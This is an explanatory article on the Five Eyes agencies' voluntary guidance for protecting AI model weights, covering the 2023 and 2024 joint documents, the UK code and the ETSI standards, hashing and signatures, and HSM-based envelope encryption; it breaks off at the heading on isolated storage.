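# Joint Five Eyes guidance on protecting AI model weights

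## Model weights, the Five Eyes agencies and what joint guidance is

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has a copy of them, knows the model's architecture and has enough hardware can run the model. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Between 2023 and 2025, its members' cyber security agencies issued three guidance documents on securing AI systems. All three are voluntary, and they vary considerably in how useful they are for protecting weights.

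The strongest controls and most specific advice on weights appear in NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agencies wrote for organisations that run other people's models, not for the companies that train them. NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) addresses the providers who develop AI systems but has little on weights. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers the data that go into a model. It never uses the word "weights", though it refers three times to "model parameters".

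### What weights are and why a copy matters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They are more or less random at the start of training. A training algorithm compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large body of data. Whatever the model has learned is in the resulting values. The agencies define weights in their 2024 document as "the learnable parameters of a deep neural network", and "weights" and "parameters" mean nearly the same thing in everyday use. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations, is a short piece of code by comparison.

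The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage that each one takes. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about one terabyte.

Two bytes per parameter is also common, and at that size the same model takes two terabytes. Either version fits on a portable drive. Training such a model takes a data centre and months of work, but anyone with access to the weights and enough time can copy them.

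In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies distinguish direct access to a model, which an attacker gains by acquiring the weights, from indirect access, which an attacker gains by querying the model through an application or service. Someone with a stolen password or access key has indirect access. The model still runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can log the queries, limit their number, refuse some of them and cancel the key once it discovers the theft. NSA and its partners advise organisations running a model to be able to block suspicious users immediately and, in a major incident, cut all inbound connections to it.

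Cutting connections does not disable a stolen copy, because the thief runs the weights on other hardware, where the maker's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply. The thief can duplicate the file, pass it on, or train the model further to weaken its built-in refusals. The maker cannot recall the copy or reliably confirm that anyone has deleted it. The thief's gains do have practical limits, since running a very large model for many users takes expensive hardware and the theft does not include the maker's later versions.

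Access to a model can sometimes give an attacker a copy of it. NCSC and its partners point out that attackers may be able to reconstruct what a model does from its answers to queries. An attacker who succeeds can keep the reconstructed model, though it is usually an approximation of the original.

### Basic security terms

Confidentiality means keeping something from being read or copied, and integrity means keeping it from being altered unnoticed. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, and the owner may not notice because the original file stays where it was. Tampering with weights breaches integrity, and an attacker who can change the file can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

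Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling data so that only the holder of a key can read them. The three forms differ in where the data are at the time:

- **At rest:** encryption covers data on a disk or other storage. A thief who takes the disk without the key gets nothing usable.
- **In transit:** encryption covers data moving across a network, usually through the protocol Transport Layer Security (TLS).
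- **In use:** protection covers data while a processor is working on them, typically inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.

In the 2025 document, NSA and its partners recommend encrypting AI data in storage, in transit and during processing, and name AES-256, a cipher with a 256-bit key, as the de facto industry standard. The last form of encryption is the hardest to apply to weights, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them into its memory to run the model. An intruder who controls the running machine may be able to read them there, however well the disk is encrypted.

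Hashes and digital signatures protect the integrity of model weights by making changes detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. A recipient can detect the change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published value. This check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature addresses this weakness because the maker produces it with a private key and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Neither technique prevents copying, and a stolen file will pass both checks.

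### The agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work on the 2023 guidelines. The British government's page *National Cyber Security Centre* describes it as a bridge between industry and government that gives advice and support, including help managing incidents.

Three American bodies took part in all three documents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that advises operators of critical infrastructure and receives incident reports around the clock. Unlike the other authors, it can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions. The contact page of the 2024 document directs American victims to CISA, their local FBI field office, or both.

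The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps to defend military and intelligence systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center led work on the 2024 document, which was the centre's first publication. According to NSA (2024), the agency set up the centre in September 2023 to detect and counter vulnerabilities in AI, to form partnerships with industry, laboratories, universities and selected foreign organisations, and to develop and promote good security practice. The centre also planned further guidance on topics including data security and model security.

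The remaining authors are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). Each is part of its country's signals intelligence agency, publishes advice and takes incident reports from domestic organisations. NCSC-NZ also has access to frontier AI models and works with their providers to understand the risks, according to its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness* (2026).

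"Five Eyes guidance" is a loose name for what these bodies produced, because only the 2024 document comes from all five partners and no one else. The 2023 guidelines carry the names of agencies from 18 countries, including Chile, Japan and Nigeria, and the 2025 document has no Canadian agency among its authors.

### How the agencies issue joint guidance, and what force it has

One agency normally leads, others contribute, and some may simply endorse the finished text. NCSC's announcement of the 2023 guidelines, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, uses the phrase "endorse and co-seal" for this last step, meaning that an agency adds its name and emblem to a text that another has led. NCSC developed those guidelines with CISA, in cooperation with 21 other agencies and ministries. The guidelines also list 17 outside organisations as contributors, including the research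 institute RAND and some of the companies with the most valuable weights to lose, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agencies then publish the text through their own channels. In May 2025, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) labelled the data security document "Joint Guidance", while the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) called it "new advice". In the United States, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged, but did not require, defence companies, federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure to review it.

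None of the three documents creates a legal duty or sets up inspections, reporting requirements or penalties, though their wording can read as mandatory. The 2023 guidelines describe what "you" do, and much of the 2024 document consists of instructions beginning with verbs such as "ensure" and "implement". The agencies provide all three documents "as is". In the 2023 guidelines, they also disclaim liability for loss or damage from the document's use, except where the law requires it. In the 2024 document, they tell readers to adapt the measures to their own uses and threats, and add that some measures will not apply everywhere.

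For comparison, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued in June 2026, requires federal agencies to fix high-risk software vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that even this directive covers the information systems of federal civilian agencies but not federal contractors, although CISA told the agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or operate those systems.

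Contracts can similarly give joint guidance force. NSA and its partners suggest that organisations consider security requirements when they draw up contracts for AI products and services. If a customer writes a recommended control into such a contract, the supplier has to comply because of the contract, not the guidance. A legislature or regulator could also adopt the controls in a binding rule.

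The agencies can revise guidance more easily than a government can amend a law. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post by Claire W published on the same day as the 2023 guidelines, commits NCSC and CISA to reviewing them regularly. The agencies have also continued to issue joint statements on AI since 2025, with different concerns. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies warned that AI will speed up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. They urged leaders to assess their risk and readiness, put basic controls first, give their cyber security staff authority and resources, and keep up with changes in the threat. As NCSC-NZ presented it, the warning is about attackers who use AI and does not include a request to protect model weights.

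### Two meanings of "high-value asset"

The weights of a leading model can fairly be called a high-value asset in the ordinary sense, though the agencies word it a little differently. In the 2023 guidelines, they expect some threats to grow as attackers come to see AI systems as "high value targets", and they list models among an organisation's "AI-related assets". In the 2024 document, they warn that the rapid adoption of AI can make AI capabilities "highly valuable targets", and they call weights "a particularly critical component to protect".

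In the United States federal government, "High Value Asset" is also a formal designation with duties attached. Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by enhancing the High Value Asset Program*, a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the definition. An agency may designate federal information, or a federal information system, that falls into one or more of these categories:

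- **Informational value:** the information, or the system that handles it, is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
- **Mission essential:** the agency cannot carry out its primary essential functions in the expected time without it.
- **Federal civilian enterprise essential:** it serves a critical function in keeping the civilian side of the federal government secure and resilient.

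OMB and DHS may also make designations themselves. The memorandum replaced an earlier single definition. The CIO Council, a group of federal chief information officers, uses the same categories in its summary of the programme.

The agency must report the asset to DHS, have it assessed and plan repairs for any weaknesses the assessors find. If the agency decides not to fix a weakness, its head must sign a letter accepting the risk. CISA's *High Value Asset Program Management Office* sets a minimum of one assessment every three years. CISA leads the assessments of Tier 1 systems, which it rates as having a critical impact on the agency and the nation. A qualified assessor can do the others.

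None of the three joint documents gives weights High Value Asset status, and weights on a company's own servers would not ordinarily qualify, since they are neither federal information nor part of a federal system. Weights could come under the programme if an agency ran a model on its own system, or had a contractor run it on the agency's behalf, and then designated that system. The programme also excludes national security systems, which follow separate rules. NSA intended the 2024 document, which contains the strongest advice on weights, mainly for the owners of those systems and for defence companies, so many of its intended readers fall outside the programme.

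## The 2023 guidelines: weights as one asset among many

The 21 agencies and ministries that published the 2023 guidelines with NCSC and CISA include the French cyber security agency ANSSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. The outside contributors included RAND, the leading AI developers, data and software companies such as Databricks and Palantir, and research bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute. The agencies thank them in one list, without saying what each contributed.

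The guidelines have four parts, which follow the life of an AI system: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The agencies wrote them for providers of any AI system and aligned them closely with existing practice for ordinary software, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework. The guidelines mention weights by name only three times, once in the design part and twice in the deployment part, and only one of those passages is about theft.

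### Importing other people's weights

In the design section, NCSC and its partners tell providers to scan third-party models and "serialised weights" when importing them, and to isolate or sandbox them. Providers should treat these files as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run commands on their machines.

Serialising a model means saving it from a computer's memory to a file. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others, such as Python's pickle format, also hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading program carries out. An attacker can hide commands among those instructions. Attackers can also exploit the model's architecture. The agencies link to a demonstration that uses a malicious "Lambda layer" in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. A Lambda layer lets a model's maker insert custom code between its ordinary layers, and the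 code runs when the model does.

A scanner looks for suspicious instructions before anyone loads the file, but it can miss new or well-disguised ones. A sandbox limits the damage from those by opening the file in a restricted environment with little or no access to the network or the rest of the machine. Both measures protect the organisation that imports the file. They can also help prevent the theft of weights, since malicious code running inside a developer's network may be able to reach the developer's own weights.

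### Direct and indirect access

The passage on theft is in the deployment section, under the heading "Protect your model continuously". NCSC and its partners distinguish direct from indirect access and warn that either may allow an attacker to reconstruct what the model does or the data it was trained on. Stolen weights can therefore expose confidential training data as well as the model.

The agencies recommend protecting against indirect access with controls on the query interface that detect and prevent attempts to access, change or extract confidential information. They recommend "implementing standard cyber security best practices" against direct access, but do not specify there which practices they mean. The further reading includes general frameworks, such as CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals for critical infrastructure, but nothing specific to storing weights.

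The guidelines give providers more help with the query interface, though the advice is spread over several sections. In the design section, the agencies advise giving users usable answers without revealing unnecessary detail to an attacker. Labeling a photograph "cat" reveals less than adding a probability of 0.9132, because precise probabilities help an attacker work out how the model separates categories. An attacker who gets less detail in each answer usually needs more queries. In the section on operation, the agencies advise logging queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice unusual numbers or patterns. They cite a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that attackers can extract models through queries.

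The agencies also mention two privacy-enhancing technologies. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise, usually during training, so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. It protects the training data but doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. In principle it could keep weights encrypted while the model runs, but the calculations are far too slow for routine use with large models. The agencies warn that the strongest guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply, and suggest these technologies only "if appropriate".

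### Advice that covers weights without naming them

Several other passages apply to weights because they cover models or everything a provider owns. In the development section, NCSC and its partners ask providers to understand the value of their AI-related assets, including which ones represent a large investment and which would help an attacker who gained access to them. The weights of an expensive model fit both descriptions. Providers should also know where their assets are, assess and accept the risks, and have tools to track, authenticate, secure and version-control them.

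Finding every copy of a model's weights can take work. Training programs save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of progress. Researchers may copy a model to test it or train it further, and each group of servers that answers customers' queries needs its own copy. A developer that inventories only the released version could miss most of the copies.

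The advice on infrastructure deals with this problem most directly. The agencies say providers should apply appropriate access controls to models and their training pipelines, "in research and development as well as deployment", and should segregate environments that hold sensitive code or data. They say this will help against ordinary cyber attacks that aim to steal a model. Segregation means an intruder who takes over an office laptop or a test server does not automatically reach the machines that hold the weights. Controls matter during research because researchers often need broad access, and a model may exist for months before its release.

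Other measures help providers recover from a compromise. Providers should be able to restore their assets to a known good state, and should keep offline backups of critical digital resources. If an attacker alters the weights, the provider can restore a trusted earlier version. Restoring the weights does not help after a theft, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so the provider has to guard the backups as carefully as the original.

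The agencies use stricter wording for logs than for other assets, advising providers to treat them as sensitive data and protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. The passage on assets has no equivalent sentence for weights. However, the agencies also advise providers to treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could cause serious harm, including a leak of confidential information, and the theft of a leading model's weights would fit that description.

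### Hashing and signing a finished model

The most precise instruction on weights concerns integrity. NCSC and its partners tell providers to compute and share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that systems using a model can validate it. They also tell providers to include these in the model's documentation.

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and stored its weights in a one-terabyte file. A customer will run the model on its own servers. The check works as follows:

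1. The developer runs the file through SHA-256, a standard hash function. The result is a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. It has the same length whatever the size of the file.
2. The developer signs this value with its private key.
3. The developer sends the file to the customer and publishes the hash, the signature and the matching public key.
4. The customer runs SHA-256 on the file it received and compares the result with the published hash.
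5. The customer uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to the hash it has just computed.

The chance that a damaged or altered file would produce the same hash by accident is 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77. No one knows of a practical way to produce such a file deliberately. If both checks pass, the customer can be confident it has the file the developer signed, as long as the developer has kept its private key secret and the customer has the right public key.

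The table shows what the customer would find after five different attacks.

| What the attacker does | Hash check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the file on its way to the customer | Fails | Fails |
| Replaces the file and the published hash | Passes | Fails |
| Steals the private key, signs an altered file and replaces the published hash | Passes | Passes |
| Alters the weights before the developer hashes them | Passes | Passes |
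| Copies the file and leaves the original alone | Passes | Passes |

The agencies allow providers to share "hashes and/or signatures", so a provider can follow the advice by publishing only a hash, which would leave its customers unprotected if an attacker replaced the hash. A signature is reliable only while the private key is safe, so the agencies call good key management essential and link to the NCSC's guidance on running a public key infrastructure.

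Hashing the weights as soon as training ends leaves little time for anyone to alter them unnoticed afterwards, but training itself may take months. The agencies include checkpoints in this advice, listing them under datasets. To detect tampering during training, a developer would have to hash each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before resuming from it. These hashes still would not reveal that someone had corrupted the training data, because the developer would be hashing a model that was already flawed.

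Neither check detects copying, so a developer can follow the guidelines' clearest advice on weights and be no better protected against theft. Publishing the hash may even help a thief, since a buyer of stolen weights can compare the copy with the published value to confirm that it is complete and genuine. Customers need the hashes, though, so this is not a good reason to withhold them.

### Outcomes without methods

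NCSC and its partners mostly describe the result they want, such as "You know where your assets reside", and leave the method to the provider. They expect the provider to choose its controls using a threat model, which is the provider's own assessment of who might attack the system, how, and what the effects would be. They say the approach to confidentiality will "depend considerably on the use case and the threat model".

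It makes sense to write the guidelines this way because they apply to all types of machine learning, from a shop's sales forecasts to the largest language models. A small company that could retrain its model over a weekend has little reason to lock the weights in a special facility, and requiring it to do so would waste money better spent on more likely threats. The agencies accept that some of the guidelines will not apply directly to every organisation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) labelled its web version of the same text as written for small and medium businesses, large organisations and infrastructure, and government. Agencies from 18 countries, with different laws and resources, could also agree more easily on outcomes than on technical specifications.

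It is hard to check whether a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, has followed the guidelines. If an auditor asked two such developers whether they apply appropriate access controls to their models, one that lets 20 employees read the weights and one that lets 2,000 could both answer yes. The guidelines do not limit how many people may have access or how much data may leave the network, and they do not require developers to encrypt the weights or log each time someone reads the file. They also do not specify the kind of attacker that a developer's defences should withstand.

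The threat model does not solve this problem, because the developer writes it. A company that is short of time or money could assume a weak attacker, choose controls to match and still describe them as appropriate.

An auditor could check whether a developer published a hash or signature when training ended and whether it scans imported models. However, both measures deal with tampering or malicious files. The guidelines contain no measure for keeping a developer's own weights confidential that is specific enough for an auditor to check.

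The main text of the guidelines is general because they cover so much, but the agencies could have added a stricter annex, with testable requirements, for the few companies with the most valuable weights. An auditor can check whether a developer encrypts its weights, who can open them and whether the system records each access, and a second auditor should get the same answers. Testable standards are sometimes hard to write for a model's behavior, because it can vary from one run to the next and independent testers may get different results.

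### The UK code and the ETSI standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned similar principles into numbered provisions. When it announced the code, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) said it had worked closely with NCSC and planned to submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 123 organisations and individuals replied to the consultation, and 80% supported the plan.

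The code is voluntary, but its wording is firmer than the guidelines'. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement of the code and "should" as a recommendation. The code also names who is responsible for each principle. Developers create or adapt models, and system operators deploy them within their own infrastructure. A company that both trains and runs a model has both roles.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published in April of that year as Technical Specification (TS) 104 223, contains essentially the same provisions under new numbers. The ones that matter most for weights are:

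| Subject | UK code | ETSI | What the provision asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential weights | 5.4.2 | 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers shall protect them proportionately |
| Inventory | 5.1 | 5.2.1-1 | Developers, system operators and those who control data shall keep a full list of their assets |
| Recovery | 5.3.1 | 5.2.1-3.1 | System operators should be able to restore a known good state |
| Access control | 6.1 | 5.2.2-1 | Developers and system operators shall review their access controls and identify suitable measures for models and pipelines |
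| Query interface | 6.2 | 5.2.2-2 | Developers shall apply controls against attacks, for example limits on the rate of queries |
| Separate environments | 6.3 | 5.2.2-3 | Developers shall create dedicated environments for development and tuning |
| Hashes | 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers shall release hashes for model components that they make available to others |
| Reverse engineering | 9.4 | 5.2.5-4 | Developers should check that outputs do not allow users to work out non-public parts of the model |

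Only the provision on confidential weights uses the word "weights". It applies where weights "could be confidential", which exempts developers who publish theirs, and it calls for "proportionate protections" without listing any. Proportionality was a deliberate choice. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of presentation slides, gives "reasonable/proportionate requirements" as a reason for the AI industry to support the standard.

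The code's numbered provisions are less demanding than the 2023 guidelines on some points. The guidelines call for hashes or signatures as soon as training ends, while the code calls for hashes only for components that developers share, sets no deadline and does not mention signatures. A company that offers its model only through a query interface may therefore not have to hash anything. The code also replaces the instruction to scan and sandbox imported weights with a general duty to assess the risks of external components. Its 13 principles do not include "Protect your model continuously", the guidelines' heading for the advice on theft, although most of them are close to other headings in the guidelines.

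The code adds a principle on disposal. The version ETSI published requires developers and system operators who retire a model to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". This requirement doesn't mention weights, but an old copy of them can still be valuable to a thief, so a careful developer would delete it or continue to guard it.

The detail missing from the code appears in the separate *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The guide works through four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a company selling access to its own large language model, and a small organisation releasing an open model. Sotiropoulos advises the company selling access to its model to keep the weights in protected, isolated storage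 in a dedicated enclave, a measure taken from the 2024 joint guidance. The company should also encrypt the model files, restrict access by role, require multi-factor authentication and set up automatic alerts for access to the weights.

Sotiropoulos also makes the advice on hashes more practical. A developer releasing an open model should post its SHA-256 hash on the model-sharing site, on its own website and in its code repository. An attacker would then have to change all three to hide a substitution. A company that sells access to its model should keep hashes of each version internally, and provide them when another firm, such as a cloud provider, hosts the model.

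These are examples, and developers can meet the code in other ways. An auditor could still start with them, since an auditor can check whether alerts exist or whether weights sit in a separate enclave. Sotiropoulos leaves out how to verify that an organisation conforms to each provision, on the grounds that standards bodies have their own process for that.

In December 2025, ETSI issued a successor to this text as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the provisions on weights and hashes unchanged (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies in Europe adopt such standards as their own, and Slovenia's did so in January 2026, according to a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). Adoption does not oblige companies to comply unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI has also produced TS 104 033, a specification for the computing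 platforms that train and run models, which covers the protection of the models on them, according to CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms*.

The September 2025 draft of the European Standard, which iTeh Standards reproduces, refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing whether an AI system conforms. Assessors could therefore check frontier developers against numbered provisions, which was not possible with the 2023 guidelines. They would still have to decide what counts as proportionate for the confidentiality of weights.

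## The 2024 deployment guidance: the controls it sets for weights

NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and six partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* on 15 April 2024 (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). The document expands on the deployment and operation parts of the 2023 guidelines. It describes who should have access to model weights, where to keep the encryption keys, and what kind of network should surround the weights.

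Only three of the five controls appear under the heading "Protect model weights". The other two, the two-person rules and the advice on encryption keys, come earlier, in lists about system architecture and configuration, so anyone who reads only the section on weights will miss them.

| Control | How it works | Threat it addresses | Qualifier in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for a set of privileged users, under two-person control and two-person integrity | No one can reach or handle the weights alone | One dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen account | "For example" |
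| Encryption at rest, with keys in a hardware security module | The disk holds unreadable data, and a separate device guards the key | Theft of a disk, a backup or the stored file | None, though weights are one item in an "e.g." list |
| Hardened interfaces | Software gives out as little as the task requires | Theft through a tool or service that can reach the weights, or repeated querying | None for hardening; "for example" for minimal output |
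| Hardware protections for weight storage | Staff disable unneeded communication hardware and limit physical leakage | Someone close to the equipment, or with a foothold on it | "As feasible"; "for example" for both measures |
| Isolated storage | The weights sit in a vault, in a highly restricted zone or behind a hardware security module | An intruder who spreads from another part of the network | None for isolation; "for example" for the three options |

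NSA and its partners offer two-person access as one example of how to fix a weakness identified by the threat model. An organisation that fixes its weaknesses in some other way, or whose threat model overlooks insiders, could therefore follow the guidance without adopting two-person access. The instruction on encryption is firmer because it specifies both the method and where to keep the keys.

Suppose a defence contractor, the kind of company NSA intended the document for, licenses a model with one terabyte of weights and runs it on its own servers. The contractor has 300 analysts who query the model and 12 engineers who maintain it. The rest of this section applies each control to this contractor.

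### Two-person access

NSA and its partners do not define two-person control or two-person integrity. Both terms come from the handling of weapons and secret codes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of the material by at least two authorised people, each of whom must know the security requirements and be able to tell when the other is doing something wrong. Two-person integrity concerns storage and handling, and is close to NIST's *dual authorization*, which prevents individual access by requiring at least two authorised people to be present and take part. A safe with two combinations, each known to a different person, provides two-person integrity. Two-person control also requires both people to watch what happens once the safe is open.

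The contractor could apply the rules to a file like this:

1. An engineer who needs to copy the weights submits a request that gives the reason.
2. A second authorised engineer reviews it. The system does not let anyone approve their own request.
3. The system gives the first engineer access to the file for one hour, from one machine.
4. The second engineer follows the session and can end it.
5. The system records the request, the approval and every command.

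Many companies would stop after the third step. That step prevents one person from getting access alone, but it doesn't meet NIST's definition of two-person control because no one watches the work. An engineer with permission to move the weights to a test server could send a second copy somewhere else.

These rules stop a lone insider or an outsider who has tricked one engineer out of a password, but not two engineers who work together or an attacker who takes over the approval system. The contractor should therefore protect that system as carefully as the weights and require two people for any change to its settings.

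Requiring approval is harder for the server that runs the model, because it has to read the weights through its own machine account every time it starts. If it restarts overnight after a power cut, no one is there to approve the request. The contractor could require two engineers to authorise each start, but the analysts then couldn't use the model until both had responded. If the server starts automatically, an attacker who controls its account can read the weights without anyone's approval. NSA and its partners do not discuss this choice.

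### Encryption at rest and the hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. A program sends data to the HSM, which does the calculation internally and returns only the result. An intruder who takes over the program can send requests to the HSM while the intrusion lasts but cannot extract the key.

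NSA and its partners tell organisations to encrypt sensitive AI information at rest, including weights, outputs and logs, and to keep the keys in an HSM. In the advice on isolation, they also suggest storing the weights themselves "using an HSM". Some readers may take this to mean putting the file inside the device, but HSMs are built to hold keys. Microsoft limits each instance of its Azure Cloud HSM service to 3,200 keys of the AES type. At 32 bytes for a 256-bit key, the total is:

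3,200 keys × 32 bytes = 102,400 bytes, or about 100 kilobytes.

The contractor's weights are about ten million times larger. Passing the weights through an HSM without storing them there would also be slow. Amazon Web Services (AWS) accepts at most 4 kilobytes of data in a direct request to its HSM-backed encryption service, according to AWS's *Encrypt*. Microsoft gives a speed of 10,000 AES operations per second for pieces of that size, when only one of an instance's three partitions is available. At that speed, decrypting the weights would take:

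1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,000 bytes = 250,000,000 operations

250,000,000 operations ÷ 10,000 per second = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

With all three partitions, it could take a little over two hours. The contractor would have to wait that long at every start.

In practice, the HSM guards a key that protects another key. AWS describes this arrangement, called envelope encryption, as common to all key management systems. It works as follows:

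1. A server creates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The HSM encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key, the key-encryption key, which never leaves the device.
3. The server stores the wrapped data key and erases the readable one.
4. When the model has to start, the server sends the wrapped key to the HSM. The HSM checks that the server has permission, unwraps the key and returns it.
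5. The server uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its own memory.

The HSM handles only 32 bytes, which takes a fraction of a second, and the server's ordinary processors do the rest. Microsoft recommends this design for large amounts of data, with only the key-encryption key in the HSM.

Envelope encryption protects the weights from a thief who steals a disk or backup tape, and from a storage administrator who copies the file but has no permission to use the HSM. It also helps the contractor notice suspicious access. If the HSM logs each request and the model restarts once a month, an unexplained request between restarts deserves investigation.

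The weak point is the fourth step, when the data key leaves the HSM. An intruder on the server can take the key from memory and use it on any computer to decrypt a stolen copy of the file, without needing the key-encryption key, which stays safe. Withdrawing permission at the HSM may not help immediately. According to Microsoft, Azure services that encrypt stored data with a customer's key contact the HSM only a few times an hour, cache the results and check periodically that they still have permission.

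### Encryption does not guarantee integrity

NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic methods, digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that no one has changed it. For example, they suggest encrypting safetensors files "to protect their integrity and confidentiality". Safetensors is a format that stores weights without program code. Encryption keeps these files confidential, but only some types of encryption also protect their integrity.

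Counter mode, a common way of using the AES cipher, shows the problem. The cipher turns the key into a long stream of bits, S, and combines it with the weights, P, to give the encrypted file, C:

C = P ⊕ S

The symbol ⊕ means "flip each bit on the left wherever the matching bit on the right is 1". Combining C with S again recovers P. Now suppose an attacker who does not have the key flips some bits of the encrypted file, in a pattern D. The contractor's server decrypts the altered file and gets:

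(C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = P ⊕ D

The attacker's changes carry over directly to the decrypted weights. One bit of each weight records its sign, so flipping that bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. Decryption succeeds without an error message. Anyone who knows the file's layout can work out which bits to change.

Authenticated encryption prevents this. It calculates a short tag from the key and the encrypted data, and the software rejects the file if the tag does not match. AES-GCM is the best-known version. The security company Thales uses it to protect the confidentiality and integrity of keys that its customers store encrypted outside their HSMs. The AES-GCM standard limits a single message to about 69 gigabytes, so the contractor would have to split its weights into at least 15 pieces and authenticate their order.

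A correct tag shows only that the file came from someone with the secret key, and people other than the model's developer may have that key. The contractor therefore needs the developer's signature to check what it received, and authenticated encryption to protect its own stored copy. Organisations that follow the full instruction, which includes signatures, will have this protection, but those that follow only the example may not.

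### Interfaces that give out less

NSA and its partners want organisations to harden "interfaces for accessing model weights" so that an attacker needs more effort to copy the weights out. The most direct way is to review the internal tools that engineers and servers use to fetch the file. The contractor could remove any function that exports the whole file, and allow the model server's account, but not office accounts, to read the weights.

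The agencies give the example of the application programming interface (API) through which analysts' software queries the model. They say APIs should return only the minimum data needed for the task, "to inhibit model inversion". However, model inversion recovers information about the training data. The query-based threat to weights is model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. NSA's later guidance on AI supply chains lists inversion among the risks to data, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

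Minimal output is still a reasonable control against both attacks, and the contractor could apply it by leaving the model's probability for each word out of the API's responses. The difference between the attacks matters more for testing and monitoring. To test for inversion, the contractor would check whether answers reveal personal or confidential records from the training data. To detect extraction, it would look for someone collecting large numbers of answers.

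NSA and its partners also advise monitoring for attempts to collect the model's responses in bulk, and for very frequent or repetitive inputs. An analyst whose queries suddenly jump from 40 a day to 40,000 would be easy to spot. An attacker who spreads varied questions over 50 accounts would be harder to catch, because the contractor would have to compare activity across accounts.

### Hardware protections

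The guidance gives two examples of hardware measures, both to be applied "as feasible". The first is to disable communication capabilities that the storage equipment does not need. A server may come with wireless networking, USB ports, spare network sockets and a small built-in computer for remote management that runs even when the main machine is off. An attacker could use any of these to get in or to take the weights out. The contractor can remove the wireless card, block the USB ports and connect the management computer only to a separate network. This makes it harder for a technician to plug in a portable drive, or for malicious software to open a connection that bypasses the main firewall.

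The second measure is protection against "emanation or side channel techniques". Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, heat and sound, and its power use varies with its workload. An attacker nearby with a suitable receiver may be able to learn something about the data from these signals. Timing is also a side channel, because a program on a shared machine can sometimes infer what another program is doing from small delays. Shielded rooms, filtered power supplies and distance from public areas reduce leaks through emissions and power use, while running nothing else on the same machine reduces leaks through timing.

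NSA and its partners limit this advice to "model weight storage". Processors also leak information when they work with data, and the contractor does most of that work on accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, so it would be sensible to apply the same protections there. The agencies don't specify a level of shielding or a test for it, so each organisation decides what is feasible.

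### Isolated storage

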